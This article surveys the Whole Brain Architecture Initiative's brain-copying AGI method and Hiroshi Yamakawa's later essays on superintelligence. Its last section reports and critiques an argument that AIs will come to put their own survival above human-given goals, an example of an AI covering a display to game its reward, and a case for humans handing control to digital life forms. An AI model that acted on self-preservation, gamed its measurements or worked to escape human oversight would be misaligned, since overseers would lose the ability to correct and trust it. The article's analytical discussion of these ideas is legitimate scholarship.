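# Hiroshi Yamakawa and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative: a plan for brain-inspired AGI and for coexistence with AI

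## The organisation, its reason for copying the brain, and its design data

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) is a Japanese nonprofit that promotes building human-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) by copying the brain's architecture. AGI is AI that can solve many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, about as flexibly as a human. In WBAI's whole brain architecture (WBA) approach, engineers write software modules that match brain regions and link them in the same pattern as the nerve fibres between those regions. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, co-founded the organisation and chairs it. Its target date is 2030. Yamakawa now also writes about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in general intellectual ability, and about how people might live alongside it if they cannot control it.

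### From a seminar to a nonprofit

In an interview that the Future of Life Institute published as *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa recalls an early interest in both physics and psychology, and a dislike of the AI he met as a student in the 1980s, which tried to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols that described the world. He took a master's degree in physics, switched to neural networks in 1989, and wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. About two years later, he found out that Chris Watkins had introduced Q-learning, now a standard method in that field, at around the same time as his own work.

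According to Yamakawa's profile on the forum LessWrong, he joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992, founded the Dwango AI Laboratory in 2014 and directed it until March 2019. Dwango, an internet company best known for a video-sharing site, became interested in AGI through shogi (Japanese chess). Its chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, had been staging matches between professional players and computer programs and could see the professionals losing ground.

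By then Yamakawa was already meeting with like-minded researchers, including Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. They held their first open seminar on whole brain architecture on 19 December 2013. Kawakami attended one in 2014, Yamakawa then received an offer, and the Dwango laboratory opened that October. The seminar's organisers spent 2014 and 2015 defining their approach. They registered WBAI as a nonprofit in August 2015, which the book chapter *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016) gives as its founding date.

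WBAI's stated vision is a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity. Its mission is to promote open development of whole brain architecture, so that a human-friendly AGI becomes a public good. Its values are "Study, Imagine and Build". In the 2017 interview, Yamakawa gave two reasons why he expected the approach to serve these goals. He thought that if many developers contribute to one shared platform modelled on the brain, no one party is likely to own the result. He also expected that an AI with a brain-like design would more easily come to share human behaviour and values, and that people would find it easier to communicate with.

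Neither reason is very strong as it stands. WBAI publishes its design data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it, including companies, so a private firm could still build the first complete system. A shared architecture also would not determine an AI's values, since humans all have roughly the same brain architecture and still disagree violently about what matters. It might make the AI's thinking easier for people to follow, though, which is worth having.

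WBAI encourages the work and leaves most of the building to others. In its early years it ran a seminar every other month, held hackathons, and supported software tools such as BriCA, a platform for joining machine-learning modules. The winners of the first hackathon modelled the development of place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The winners' talk appears in the programme of a 2015 conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, BICA's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015).

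The activity has continued on a modest scale. The University of Tokyo's *Publications* list includes a paper from the first International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop, held in July 2024, and ICONIP (2025), a conference on neural information processing, hosted the third. In April 2026, *WBAI Incentive Award 2026* (Yamakawa, 2026) invited nominations for a yearly prize of 50,000 yen and announced an eleventh symposium for that summer or autumn. One of the prize's 2025 winners, Meysam Hashemi, had helped build a "virtual brain twin", a model that applies statistical inference to the wiring of an individual patient's brain.

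### Why copy the brain at all

The main argument for the approach concerns the difficulty of searching for an AGI design, and Yamakawa (2021) sets it out most fully in *The whole brain architecture approach*. He argues that no existing theory of intelligence is broad enough to build a whole mind from. An AGI will therefore have to combine many computational mechanisms, each with its own job, and its designers must decide which mechanisms to use and how to connect them. With only twenty modules there are 380 possible one-way links between pairs, and so 2^380 possible wiring patterns (a number with 115 digits), before anyone has chosen what goes inside each module. Tuning systems for one limited problem after another is a poor way to search so many designs. A computer could search them automatically, but Yamakawa judged in 2021 that the computation needed was out of reach for the time being.

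The brain is one point in this space that everybody agrees works, so the proposal is to look only at designs that resemble it. Yamakawa claims that a brain-like design is a sensible first target, and one that researchers with very different ideas could agree on. He does not claim that AGI has to be brain-like, and he grants that machine intelligence need not obey biological limits.

Agreement matters to him because researchers had trouble pooling their work in earlier efforts. Projects like ACT-R and Soar, two long-running attempts to write down a general architecture for cognition, put a heavy design burden on their researchers. The fields closest to WBAI's also hadn't been accumulating design data in a standard form.

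The premise about combination is the weak one. Since 2021, developers have built the most capable AI systems by taking a fairly simple, repetitive neural network, making it very large, and training it on a huge body of text, images and other data. The network's internal organisation emerges during training, so nobody has to pick a wiring pattern for twenty specialised modules. This makes the search argument a much weaker reason to think that copying the brain is the quickest way to *general* ability. It doesn't affect the case for copying the brain to achieve *human-like* ability, where resemblance is part of the goal, and WBAI's definition of its aim has included the word "human-like" from the start.

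Researchers can also combine the two routes. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) added a removable set of expert modules to large models that handle several kinds of input, and used a map of seven large-scale brain networks to supervise their training. The benefit was largest where the original model had the most room to improve. The evidence is still thin (three base models, and one main training run for most comparisons), and larger benchmarks are needed to establish an effect on accuracy. The paper uses the brain as a hint for organising one part of a trained model, whereas WBAI's plan takes the layout of the entire system from the brain, in far finer detail than seven networks.

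People also confuse the WBA approach with whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's physical processes closely enough to reproduce its intelligence. WBAI's session at the 2015 conference ended with a panel on this distinction. An emulation succeeds to the extent that it reproduces the physics, so scientists would need equations for every process that matters and measurements of the whole brain's activity at fine resolution in space and time. Yamakawa saw no way to predict when they would have either. Even with a complete recording, they would still have to work out what the activity is for. The WBA approach requires much less. It uses the brain's wiring as what he called in 2017 a "coarse reference" and lets engineers fill each module with any mechanism that works.

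### Splitting the work, and choosing a level of detail

When the approach began, nobody knew a practical way to turn neuroscience into software. The University of Tokyo's *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), a press release on Yamakawa's paper, lists three obstacles that became clear after some years of trying. Few people know both neuroscience and software development, and training more of them is hard. There are too many findings about the whole brain for one person to keep in mind while designing. Designers must also choose the right level of detail to copy.

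To address the first two obstacles, Yamakawa separates design from implementation. People who understand the brain write a specification, called the brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers who may know little about the brain build from it. The BRA consists mainly of a map of the anatomy and one or more diagrams of what the designers propose each part computes. Designers can also add notes on observed neural activity.

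The answer to the third obstacle is to copy the brain at a middle level of detail, somewhere between a whole organ and a single cell, which neuroscientists call mesoscopic. A copy of only the large organs (the neocortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and so on) has too little detail to determine how thinking and behaviour arise. Copying the inside of each neuron, including its metabolism, makes the design unmanageable, and the model then needs far more computing power to run. Yamakawa sets the lower limit of the middle level with a unit of his own.

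That unit is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons of one type in one brain region. Yamakawa chose it by analogy with software. When one component of a program passes a value to another, the two must agree on what the value means. If the sender passes a speed, for example, the receiver has to treat it as a speed. Yamakawa looked for the closest equivalent to such a value in the brain. Where the tip of one neuron's axon, its output fibre, touches another neuron, the chemistry of the contact depends on the sender's cell type. All the neurons of one type in one place therefore count as the same kind of sender from the receiving side, and he infers that they carry the same kind of message.

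Individual neurons in a uniform circuit can still differ in what they signal. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) treats the circuit's output as a vector, or list of numbers. Each neuron can contribute a different number, and the list as a whole has one meaning.

WBAI calls this a working hypothesis. Yamakawa supports it with examples of well-studied brain regions where the variables in a computational model match uniform circuits. These examples are encouraging, but the regions with close matches may also be the ones scientists found easiest to model, and most of the brain has no such model to compare with.

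### The map of the anatomy

The brain information flow (BIF) is the anatomical half of the specification. It is a directed graph in which each node is a circuit and each arrow is a connection representing a bundle of axons.

A circuit can be almost any size. The primary visual cortex is a circuit, as are the whole visual cortex that contains it and the loop between the neocortex and the basal ganglia. Circuits may overlap. Uniform circuits are the smallest, and every larger circuit contains at least one. A connection may end at a circuit of any size but must start from a uniform circuit. Each arrow in the graph therefore carries the output of a single cell type and, if the hypothesis above is right, a single kind of message.

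The main entries in the data are these:

| Element | What the designer records |
|---|---|
| Any circuit | an identifier and where it comes from, names, the smaller circuits inside it, whether it is uniform, the animal species, the supporting literature |
| Uniform circuit, in addition | the neurotransmitter, whether the cells excite or inhibit their targets, the approximate number of cells, the list of circuits they project to |
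| Connection | the source and destination, the approximate number of axons, and, within the neocortex, whether it runs forward or backward in the hierarchy of regions |

The counts are tedious to collect, but a programmer who builds a neural network from the map can use them to set the sizes of its layers. They also give an upper limit on how much information a connection can carry. A thin bundle of fibres cannot carry a detailed picture, for example, so the limit helps a designer guess what the circuits at either end are doing.

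A BIF assumes no particular task. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) stresses this point and uses the format to plan an architecture for robots. The BIF is worth standardising because the brain's wiring is the same whether the animal is looking for food or recognising a face, so programmers working on quite different problems can start from one map.

Data on human wiring are too patchy to map the whole brain, so the designers use mainly human data for the neocortex and fill in much of the rest from rodents and other primates. The resulting map, which Yamakawa calls chimeric, does not match any brain that exists. This is probably a mild problem for old structures that mammals share. It is a larger one for human thought that depends on how the newer and older parts of the brain work together, because there the map joins one species' cortex to another's subcortex.

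### What each part computes

Programmers can't work out what to write from anatomy alone, so the second half of the BRA, the hypothetical component diagram (HCD), adds a guess about what each circuit does. Software engineers have long used component diagrams to plan large programs. Each box is a module with a defined job, and the lines show which module depends on which and what passes between them. In an HCD, every box must also correspond to a circuit in the BIF, and every line to a connection. The designer picks a region of interest, states its overall function, and divides that function among its circuits.

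Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that take part in choosing actions. The function he assigns to them is a form of reinforcement learning known as actor-critic learning. A program of this type has two parts. The actor chooses what to do. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead from the present situation. After each action the program compares what the critic expected with what it now has reason to expect, and the gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

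δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate for the old situation, V(s′) is its estimate for the new one, r is the reward received in between, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. For example, suppose a rat is at a junction where the critic's estimate is 4 units of reward. The rat turns left, gets 1 unit, and reaches a place where the estimate is 5. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. The result was better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate for the junction and the actor becomes more likely to turn left there next time. A negative error would lower the estimate and make a left turn less likely.

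In Yamakawa's diagram, four uniform circuits each become one component. The matrix, a compartment of the striatum, becomes the "action value calculator", which estimates how good each available action is. The substantia nigra pars compacta, a small group of cells, becomes the component that calculates the temporal-difference error. Those cells release dopamine, so the dopamine connection in the BIF becomes the line that carries the error signal in the HCD. A programmer can build these components without knowing what dopamine is, but the design must still follow the anatomy. If the action value calculator computed its own error, the system might learn just as well, but it would break the specification because in the brain that signal comes from outside the matrix.

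The example shows the format at its best, but it is an unusually easy case. Yamakawa adapted it from a 2008 paper by Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, which had paired the circuits with functions before WBAI existed. For most of the brain no such account is available, so the designer has to invent one.

### Why rival diagrams stay on file

Since an HCD is a guess, WBAI lets designers attach several to the same circuit, including ones that contradict each other. Neuroscience often has competing hypotheses that nobody can yet rule out, and Yamakawa adds that a programmer cannot tell in advance which will make the better software, so discarding one too early could mean losing the right design. WBAI also says in its guide that a diagram that suits one region in isolation may clash with those of neighbouring regions when designers try to join them, and that having alternatives keeps the project from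 getting stuck. WBAI regards the job as unfinished if only one diagram survives because the designers thought of too few. It provides a common diagram for a few functions that it considers well established, such as the coordinate systems in which the brain represents space.

Allowing several candidate diagrams for each region conflicts with the original reason for copying the brain, which was to shrink the space of designs. Every extra diagram enlarges that space again. With three candidates for each of twenty regions, there are about 3.5 billion ways to put a brain together. Many of these would fail at once, because neighbouring diagrams have to agree on the meaning of the signals that pass between them. How many would remain depends on how strictly the anatomy limits the guesses and how well designers carry out the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method, WBAI's procedure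 for making and rejecting diagrams.

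## From brain data to working software, and the 2030 target

Neuroscientists usually work out what a circuit does by recording from it and looking for activity that tracks something outside the brain, such as the animal's location or a reward. This works for place cells and for circuits close to the eyes or the muscles. In most other circuits, the activity mixes too many signals to interpret easily. The SCID method starts from the wiring instead, because anatomists have data on it for almost the whole brain, at least in rodents.

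### Making and rejecting diagrams

Yamakawa set out the method in three steps in 2021, and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative kept the same logic when it revised its guide in 2024.

Designers begin by collecting the anatomy around a region of interest and recording it as a BIF. Meanwhile, they choose the region's exact borders and its top-level function, the job the region does as a whole. They have to choose these together because the function must turn the signals entering the region into the signals leaving it. They also check that some mechanism could do the job. For the hippocampus and its neighbours, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021), in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, pointed to programs that already let a robot map a building while tracking its own position.

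The designers then divide the function among the region's circuits in as many ways as they can think of. For each component, they write down what it calculates, where it sends the result and what the result means. Each complete division is a candidate HCD. Finally, they reject candidates that conflict with evidence from neuroscience, psychology, or the study of evolution and development.

WBAI advises designers to choose a fairly wide brain region, because the anatomy of a small region with simple wiring rules out almost no possible functions.

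The 2024 guide also tells designers to distinguish what a circuit can do from what their design needs it to do. For example, two groups of neurons that inhibit each other act as a switch wherever they are in the brain. A designer might use that switch to choose between two actions. But "choosing an action" is the designer's interpretation, and it holds only if the incoming signals represent those actions.

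Yamakawa concedes that analysing a natural organ as if an engineer had built it may not give the right answer. He defends the approach by arguing that evolution selected the brain's mechanisms, so they often serve a purpose. This is a fair reason to expect a brain region to do something useful, but a weaker reason to expect each circuit to have one job, since evolution could just as well have given a circuit several jobs or spread one job over many circuits.

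### How a rat keeps track of its position

By Yamakawa's account, the method was first used in a study of path integration, the ability to work out one's position from one's own movement. A rat that runs two metres north and then one metre east from a known spot can tell where it is, even in the dark. To do this, it needs its starting position, head direction and speed.

Earlier experiments had placed this function in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Its grid cells fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. Because grid cells occur throughout the region's layers, nobody knew which cells did the calculation. In *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex of Hippocampal Formation* (2020), Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and drew a wiring diagram of the area, marking where each known type of cell occurs.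 They then wrote an algorithm for path integration and listed what a circuit would need to run it.

Seven candidates had grid cells. Five were groups of cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, and the other two were neighbouring regions, the presubiculum and parasubiculum. Small errors build up in path integration, so the chosen circuit must also send its result to the parts of the hippocampus that correct it using what the animal sees. Two of the cell groups have no route there, leaving five candidates.

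The circuit must also predict where the animal will be next, which requires an estimate of upcoming speed. By a similar elimination, the researchers had traced that estimate to either layer III or the deeper part of layer V. Of the five candidates, only layer III and the star-shaped "stellate" cells of layer II could receive this estimate from another circuit. The remaining requirements did not distinguish between these two. One of those requirements was a signal for current speed, and nobody knew where in the brain that signal originates.

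Neither remaining candidate is an established fact about the brain. The elimination depends on the algorithm, since a different one would have different requirements, and on the guess about upcoming speed. Layer III qualifies only if the estimate comes from layer V, and the researchers dropped deep layer V partly because they assumed that one region would not both make the estimate and use it. A connection could also be missing from the diagram because anatomists haven't found it yet.

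Fukawa and colleagues did suggest experiments that could help decide. For example, if cells in the parasubiculum carry the animal's position from a moment earlier, the stellate cells become the more likely answer. Such suggestions are useful from a method that includes no experiments. But the study is a poor test of SCID's main advantage, which Yamakawa claims is that it works where recordings give no clue. The researchers began with a function that others had already located, and they did much of the work of narrowing the possibilities using recordings of grid cells and speed cells.

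### From diagram to program

Machine-learning modules often behave differently from what their designer intended, and the problem grows quickly when a system contains several. Yamakawa's remedy is stub-driven development. Programmers first build the whole HCD out of stubs, which are simple placeholder components that follow fixed rules. They then replace the stubs one at a time with learning modules, checking that the system still behaves as the diagram requires. In the basal ganglia design, a programmer might begin with a fixed table of action values and later replace it with a network that learns them.

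Each HCD is for a particular task, so the resulting programs are specialists. Yamakawa plans to get from specialists to general intelligence through merge development, which he explains with two tasks. One team's program uses components A, C, D and E, with its input at A and its output at E. Another team's program uses B, C, D and F, with its input at B and its output at F. Without a common reference, the programs would have no recognisable parts in common, but if both teams follow the BIF, they can see that C and D match the same brain circuits in both programs. The teams can keep whichever version of C is more faithful to the brain, or write a new one that combines the strengths of both, and then do the same for D. What the system learns in one task can then help with the other.

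In 2021 this was still a plan. As Yamakawa acknowledges, two components that match the same circuit may do different things, because each does what its own HCD requires. Keeping only the more faithful version of C could therefore break the program that used the other version. Writing a single C that works for both tasks is a small version of the original problem of building one system that can do many things. The BIF shows where to attempt this but not how to do it.

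Programs may also drift away from the brain as developers improve them. To catch this, Yamakawa proposes four tests of fidelity:

- **Structural similarity:** do the program's parts and links match the BIF?
- **Functional similarity:** does each component behave during a task as the HCD specifies, for example by responding at the right moment?
- **Activity reproducibility:** does a component's behaviour resemble recordings from the matching circuit?
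- **Performance:** how well does the whole program do the task?

He also suggests disabling part of a program and comparing the result with the effects of brain injury or mental illness. This would be especially informative because a program can match its HCD perfectly even when the HCD is wrong about a brain region's function, and comparisons with real brains can expose that error.

The damage test is a regular part of the Brain-morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS), a framework that guides developers from a design to its evaluation. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* at a Japanese AI conference in May 2025. Developers build each uniform circuit as either a "biophysically constrained" model, which imitates the electrical spikes of real neurons, or a "biophysically agnostic"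 one, which uses an ordinary, more abstract neural network that needs less computing power. They then test the system's task performance, its match to neural activity and to the BRA's structure, and its behaviour when damaged, and revise it based on the results.

### Four milestones and an older date

Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap has four milestones:

1. a BIF for nearly the whole brain;
2. HCDs that cover nearly the whole brain;
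3. integrated software that covers nearly the whole brain;
4. a stage at which developers run that software in a virtual environment and search for AGI designs near it, while neuroscience keeps updating the constraints.

The University of Tokyo adds that after the first whole-brain software exists, most of the work will be joining and tuning modules from different projects. Yamakawa accepts that something may still be missing when all the parts work together, but he expects developers will be able to see what it is then.

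The 2030 target predates this roadmap: it was already in WBAI's slides in 2015, and was reported in 2017 to be the average of members' own estimates. People who join an organisation to build AGI from the brain are probably more hopeful about this approach than most researchers, so the average is weak evidence of how long the four milestones should take. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues wrote a later technical report, *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (2023).

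### How far the data has come

WBAI has made the most progress on the first milestone. Its WholeBIF dataset covers the entire brain, though in uneven detail. It uses a standard list of human brain regions, and designers add circuits and connections as they need them. When designers cannot find a suitable uniform circuit, they can define a temporary one and mark its source as "makeshift".

Filling in the map by hand takes too much labour, as Yamakawa's team acknowledged in the *2022 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* listed in KAKEN, a public database of Japanese research grants. The team looked for ways to extract connections from the figures in papers, and later turned to large language models. KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture* records that the team had stored data from about 250 papers and was working on ways to judge each entry's reliability. Ashihara,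 Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) then proposed a way to automate the whole job in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*.

Fukawa and colleagues needed 77 papers for one function in one brain area, so 250 is a small number for a whole brain. The grant is also small, at 74 million yen for nearly five years, ending in March 2027.

For the second milestone, WBAI in February 2023 opened BRAES (2023), a portal where researchers submit BRA data for review and publication. The work proceeds region by region. In *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsDecisionMaking*, Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues describe how the six-layered circuit of the neocortex might make decisions. Mammals have this circuit throughout the neocortex, so a correct account of it would apply to many regions of the neocortex. One of the newer datasets,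 Miyamoto, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa's *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of TM25CILsSpiralingHypothesis*, sets out a hypothesis about how the basal ganglia form habits. The grant team has also built data on fear and motivation in the amygdala.

The team plans to use language models to design and check HCDs as well. This could produce candidates much faster, but rejecting them would still require evidence from experiments. In the entorhinal study, the available evidence left two candidates that could not be ruled out.

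### A robot that loses its place

The third milestone needs working software, and work on the hippocampus shows how far WBAI's researchers have got. Taniguchi and colleagues had produced a design but had not implemented or simulated it. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization* (2024), Nakashima, Otake and colleagues built a related model and tested it on the "kidnapped robot problem", in which a robot is suddenly moved to a different place while travelling, but still estimates its position as if it were in the old one.

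The standard method, Monte Carlo localisation, keeps a large set of guesses about the robot's position and favours those that fit its laser readings. The researchers used this method to model the medial entorhinal cortex. For the hippocampus and the lateral entorhinal cortex, they used a neural network that learns to predict what the robot's camera will see. They built two versions. Model 1 treats the subregions of the hippocampus as a single unit, and Model 2 gives one of them, CA1, its own variable. In both, a quarter of the guesses come from the neural network and the rest from the standard method.

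They trained the models on a simulated robot's journeys through two virtual homes, with no kidnappings, then ran each test episode 20 times. The table compares Model 2 with the strongest conventional alternative, a version of the standard method that spreads its guesses out again when they stop fitting. The error combines position and heading, and a robot counts as recovered if its estimate comes close to the truth at least once.

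| Kidnapping episode | Error, conventional | Error, Model 2 | Recovered, conventional | Recovered, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 1, episode 10 | 2.12 | 1.01 | 0% | 45% |
| Home 1, episode 11 | 3.76 | 1.14 | 0% | 100% |
| Home 2, episode 6 | 2.13 | 0.40 | 5% | 100% |
| Home 2, episode 7 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 65% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, but the results were mixed in the 14 episodes without a kidnapping. Model 1 and Model 2 each had the lowest error in five of them, and the conventional method had the lowest in four. In three of the 14, all in the first home, Model 2's error was at least four times that of the conventional method.

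It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from copying the brain. Model 2 can estimate the robot's position directly from a camera image, whereas the conventional methods use laser readings and wheel movements. A robot that recognises the kitchen has an obvious advantage after a kidnapping, whether or not its model copies the brain. A fairer test would give the same camera images to a network of similar size with a layout not based on the hippocampus. Even Model 2 is also coarser than WBAI's specification, because it combines two hippocampal subregions in one variable.

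Some units in Model 2 kept the same activity wherever the robot was, so only part of the network distinguished between places. The researchers had not built this in directly, and they compare it with the sparse activity of CA3, another subregion of the hippocampus. The match is loose, because sparse activity in the brain normally means that few cells are active at any one time.

All this concerns one function of one part of the brain. The grant team's report listed software for several brain regions as future work. In the BITS proposal, Yamakawa and colleagues say the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". Software for nearly the whole brain is therefore a long way off, and the fourth milestone can't begin without it. WBAI could speed up a great deal if AI takes over much of the design and programming, but meeting the 2030 target looks very unlikely based on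 the published record.

### Competition from general-purpose models

General-purpose models have meanwhile advanced without a blueprint of the brain, and some people in the industry already call them AGI. Their success is especially relevant to merge development, because Yamakawa expected developers to build separate programs for separate tasks and then struggle to combine them. A large model is a single network trained on many kinds of task at once, so the tasks share its parts from the start and there is much less to merge.

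Yamakawa and colleagues reply briefly in the BITS proposal that recent AI performs remarkably well, but modelling the human brain remains a crucial challenge. That is true, but it changes the argument from 2021, when the brain was chiefly a way to reach AGI sooner. The proposal now treats a model of the brain as worth having for its own sake.

Yamakawa had already listed some uses for a brain-like AI. The first was easier communication with people. Researchers could also use it to study mental illness and cognitive impairment, and what doctors know about those conditions might help explain misbehaviour in the AI. He also mentioned mind uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to a computer. More recently, he has suggested that brain-like AI could mediate between people and superintelligence.

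These uses depend on how closely the software resembles a human brain, so the fidelity tests matter more than the target date. A system that solved problems well but failed those tests would meet the original goal of AGI, yet it would have little use in psychiatry.

Yamakawa's team is also trying to combine the two kinds of AI. According to KAKEN, the team has proposed a research roadmap towards "brain-type" language models capable of emotionally rich interaction. The first part of the brain to copy would be the amygdala.

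## Why Yamakawa expects AI to outgrow human control

Yamakawa once expected people to keep at least some control over AI. In his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he presented a vision he had written in July 2015 of what he calls an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents". Augmented humans and public AIs would form one society that balanced the happiness of all humans against the survival of the species. Nobody could fully understand this society, but humans could still "control its basic directions", and they would have to distribute its wealth properly. It is unclear how much control he had in mind. The full transcript places the society under the "purview" of a superintelligence, but the institute's edited version, *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), uses the word "support" instead.

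By 2024, Yamakawa no longer assumed that people would set the direction of AI. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024), he expects superintelligence within a decade, followed some decades or centuries later by digital life forms, his term for AI that maintains and reproduces itself as living things do. He thinks their societies would be too large and complex for people to manage.

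In 2017, Yamakawa's main fear was about weapons. He compared humanity's situation to moving from a large field, where people with bamboo spears can't wipe each other out, to a small room where everyone has bombs. Ten people in that room could watch one another, he said, but that would be impossible with ten billion. He suggested estimating a "half-life" for humanity from the number of people able to destroy it and the share who would want to. If ten million people had that power and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in any year, the yearly risk would be about 1% and humanity's half-life about 69 years. AIs that make their own decisions would add to the number of actors able to destroy humanity.

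### The argument for a handover

Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario* (2023), turn this fear into a case for humans to step down. They call whichever group has the most influence over other life through technology the "technological ruler". In a "life revolution", that role passes from humans to digital life forms. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. The goal common to all life is the "survival of information".
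2. Technology is now so powerful that a fight among the rulers could destroy the whole biosphere.
3. Rulers need to be the most intelligent beings around to govern such technology, and AI will probably overtake the human brain, which evolution improves only slowly.
4. People can't count on controlling an AI that is more intelligent than they are.
5. Conflict and waste follow from the way biological life reproduces, and digital life could avoid both.

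They conclude that "life in a broad sense", which includes AI, would last longer under digital rulers, and that people should help bring the change about.

The fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Even if developers give an AI the goal of serving people, Yamakawa and Matsuo expect it to care more about its own survival over time and to interfere with goals that others have set. In their example, an AI's reward depends on the number its camera reads on a display, so it covers the display with a piece of paper showing a better number.

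That example shows an AI cheating on a measurement, which is a real problem but different from abandoning its goal. An agent that wants to survive in order to achieve something has a reason to keep wanting that thing. If developers had succeeded in giving an AI the goal of human welfare, instrumental convergence alone wouldn't make it drop that goal. The greater danger is that they would fail to give it the right goal.

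Yamakawa and Matsuo's practical conclusion is more cautious and easier to accept. They grant that someone may find a way to control superintelligence, but they see no effective solution after a decade of discussion, so they recommend preparing for failure. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), Yamakawa also acknowledges that superintelligence may take more than a century to arrive or that humanity may decide to halt its development.

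### Following one problem through the diagram

The fifth premise takes up most of the 2023 paper. Yamakawa and Matsuo say biological life spreads by "exponential self-replication", in which nearly identical individuals keep multiplying while resources last, and each adapts to its own surroundings. They argue that this makes groups less creative and leads them to waste resources and fight. Animals favour their own kind because they can breed only within their species, and because poor communication makes strangers hard to trust. Restraint doesn't spread because groups that conserve resources are overwhelmed by those that don't.

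They organise the argument with a thinking process development diagram, a tool from the study of hazards and failures. The left side breaks one large problem into smaller ones, down to seven concrete ones. The middle gives each of these seven a solution that digital technology makes possible. The right side combines the solutions, level by level, into an answer to the large problem. The diagram has 17 numbered pairs. The table follows the part of the diagram that deals with waste.

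| Pair | Problem for biological life | Solution for digital life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rulers with powerful technology may destroy one another | Digital rulers keep society stable and thrifty |
| 3 | Similar individuals multiply and compete destructively | Society creates and activates varied individuals on demand |
| 5 | Rulers squander resources | They use the minimum necessary |
| 10 | Storing information takes many active individuals | Only the necessary individuals are active |
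| 16 | Intelligent individuals keep themselves running in order to survive | Individuals can lie dormant and restart |
| 17 | Genetic information lasts only if organisms keep copying it | Digital storage needs few copies and little energy |

The problems in the table read from top to bottom, and the solutions from bottom to top. A bird species keeps its genes only while enough living birds eat and breed, but a digital society could save a worker as a file, switch it off for fifty years and restart it when there was work. Because being switched off would not mean permanent death, the worker would have less reason to fight for resources (pair 16), and fewer workers would need to be active at once (pair 10).

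The main remedy for conflict is a distributed goal management system. Each AI derives its own sub-goals from a goal the whole society shares, and the AIs monitor one another and settle clashes. An AI confident that all the others have acceptable goals has no need to arm itself against them. Yamakawa had worked on this idea in a 2019 paper, reprinted in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*. There he assumed that developers program every agent not to lie or betray.

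The diagram lays out a claim clearly but can't show that it is true. Every solution in it addresses a problem of biological life, so it leaves out problems that only digital life would have. For example, if all the AIs share design data, one flaw could disable them all. Software can also copy itself far faster than any animal can breed. Digital life could stay dormant until needed, but an AI that ignored this rule and filled every available computer with copies of itself would have the same advantage over rivals that used fewer resources that Yamakawa and Matsuo describe in nature.

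Their account of control makes this worse. They say an intelligent AI will come to put its own survival ahead of human-given goals, yet they expect a whole society of such AIs to stay loyal to a common goal. They could reply that the common goal is survival, so no member would have a reason to rebel, but the survival of the society can conflict with the survival of one member. Probably the best defence of their position is that monitoring by equally intelligent peers may work better than monitoring by humans, but it would still have to work every time if a single failure could be catastrophic.

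### What would become of people

Yamakawa and Matsuo want humanity to retire voluntarily and to raise its digital successors with "parental love". They note that people have widened their concern from the family to the nation and then to humanity, and could widen it again. They admit that digital rulers would see humans roughly as humans now see other animals and plants.

They sketch a "soft landing" in stages. At first, humans and AI need each other because people have mental abilities that AI lacks. AI stops needing those abilities when computers can fully reproduce human intelligence. Human bodies may remain useful for some physical tasks until better robots arrive, or until AI can control human bodies directly. After that, people benefit from the digital society but contribute nothing to it, and there is "no guarantee" that its rulers will keep any friendly values they started with.

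People would then need representatives who could think at digital speed. Yamakawa and Matsuo call them "digital sapiences", AIs that carry on human culture, values and ways of thinking. Some might be uploads of particular people. They would last only as long as they contributed to the digital society, and they might persuade it to keep caring about biological humans.

Yamakawa and Matsuo match this future to a sequence of scenarios by the physicist Max Tegmark. It begins with a "libertarian utopia", where humans, cyborgs, uploads and AIs live in peace because of property rights. Next comes a "protector god" that looks after people so discreetly that many doubt it exists, and finally AIs become humanity's "descendants". The descendants scenario came fifth in a Future of Life Institute popularity survey. The favourite was an egalitarian utopia where nobody has an incentive to build superintelligence.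 Yamakawa and Matsuo dismiss that scenario as unrealistic given the race to develop AI.

They acknowledge that nobody has identified the technology that would make a digital society self-sustaining, and that digital sapiences may not be ready in time. They also can't dispel the discomfort people may feel about a final stage in which only human-like patterns survive, without human bodies. They suggest the plan may be a second-best option if humanity can't stop fighting or wasting resources, or if AI is about to displace humanity anyway.

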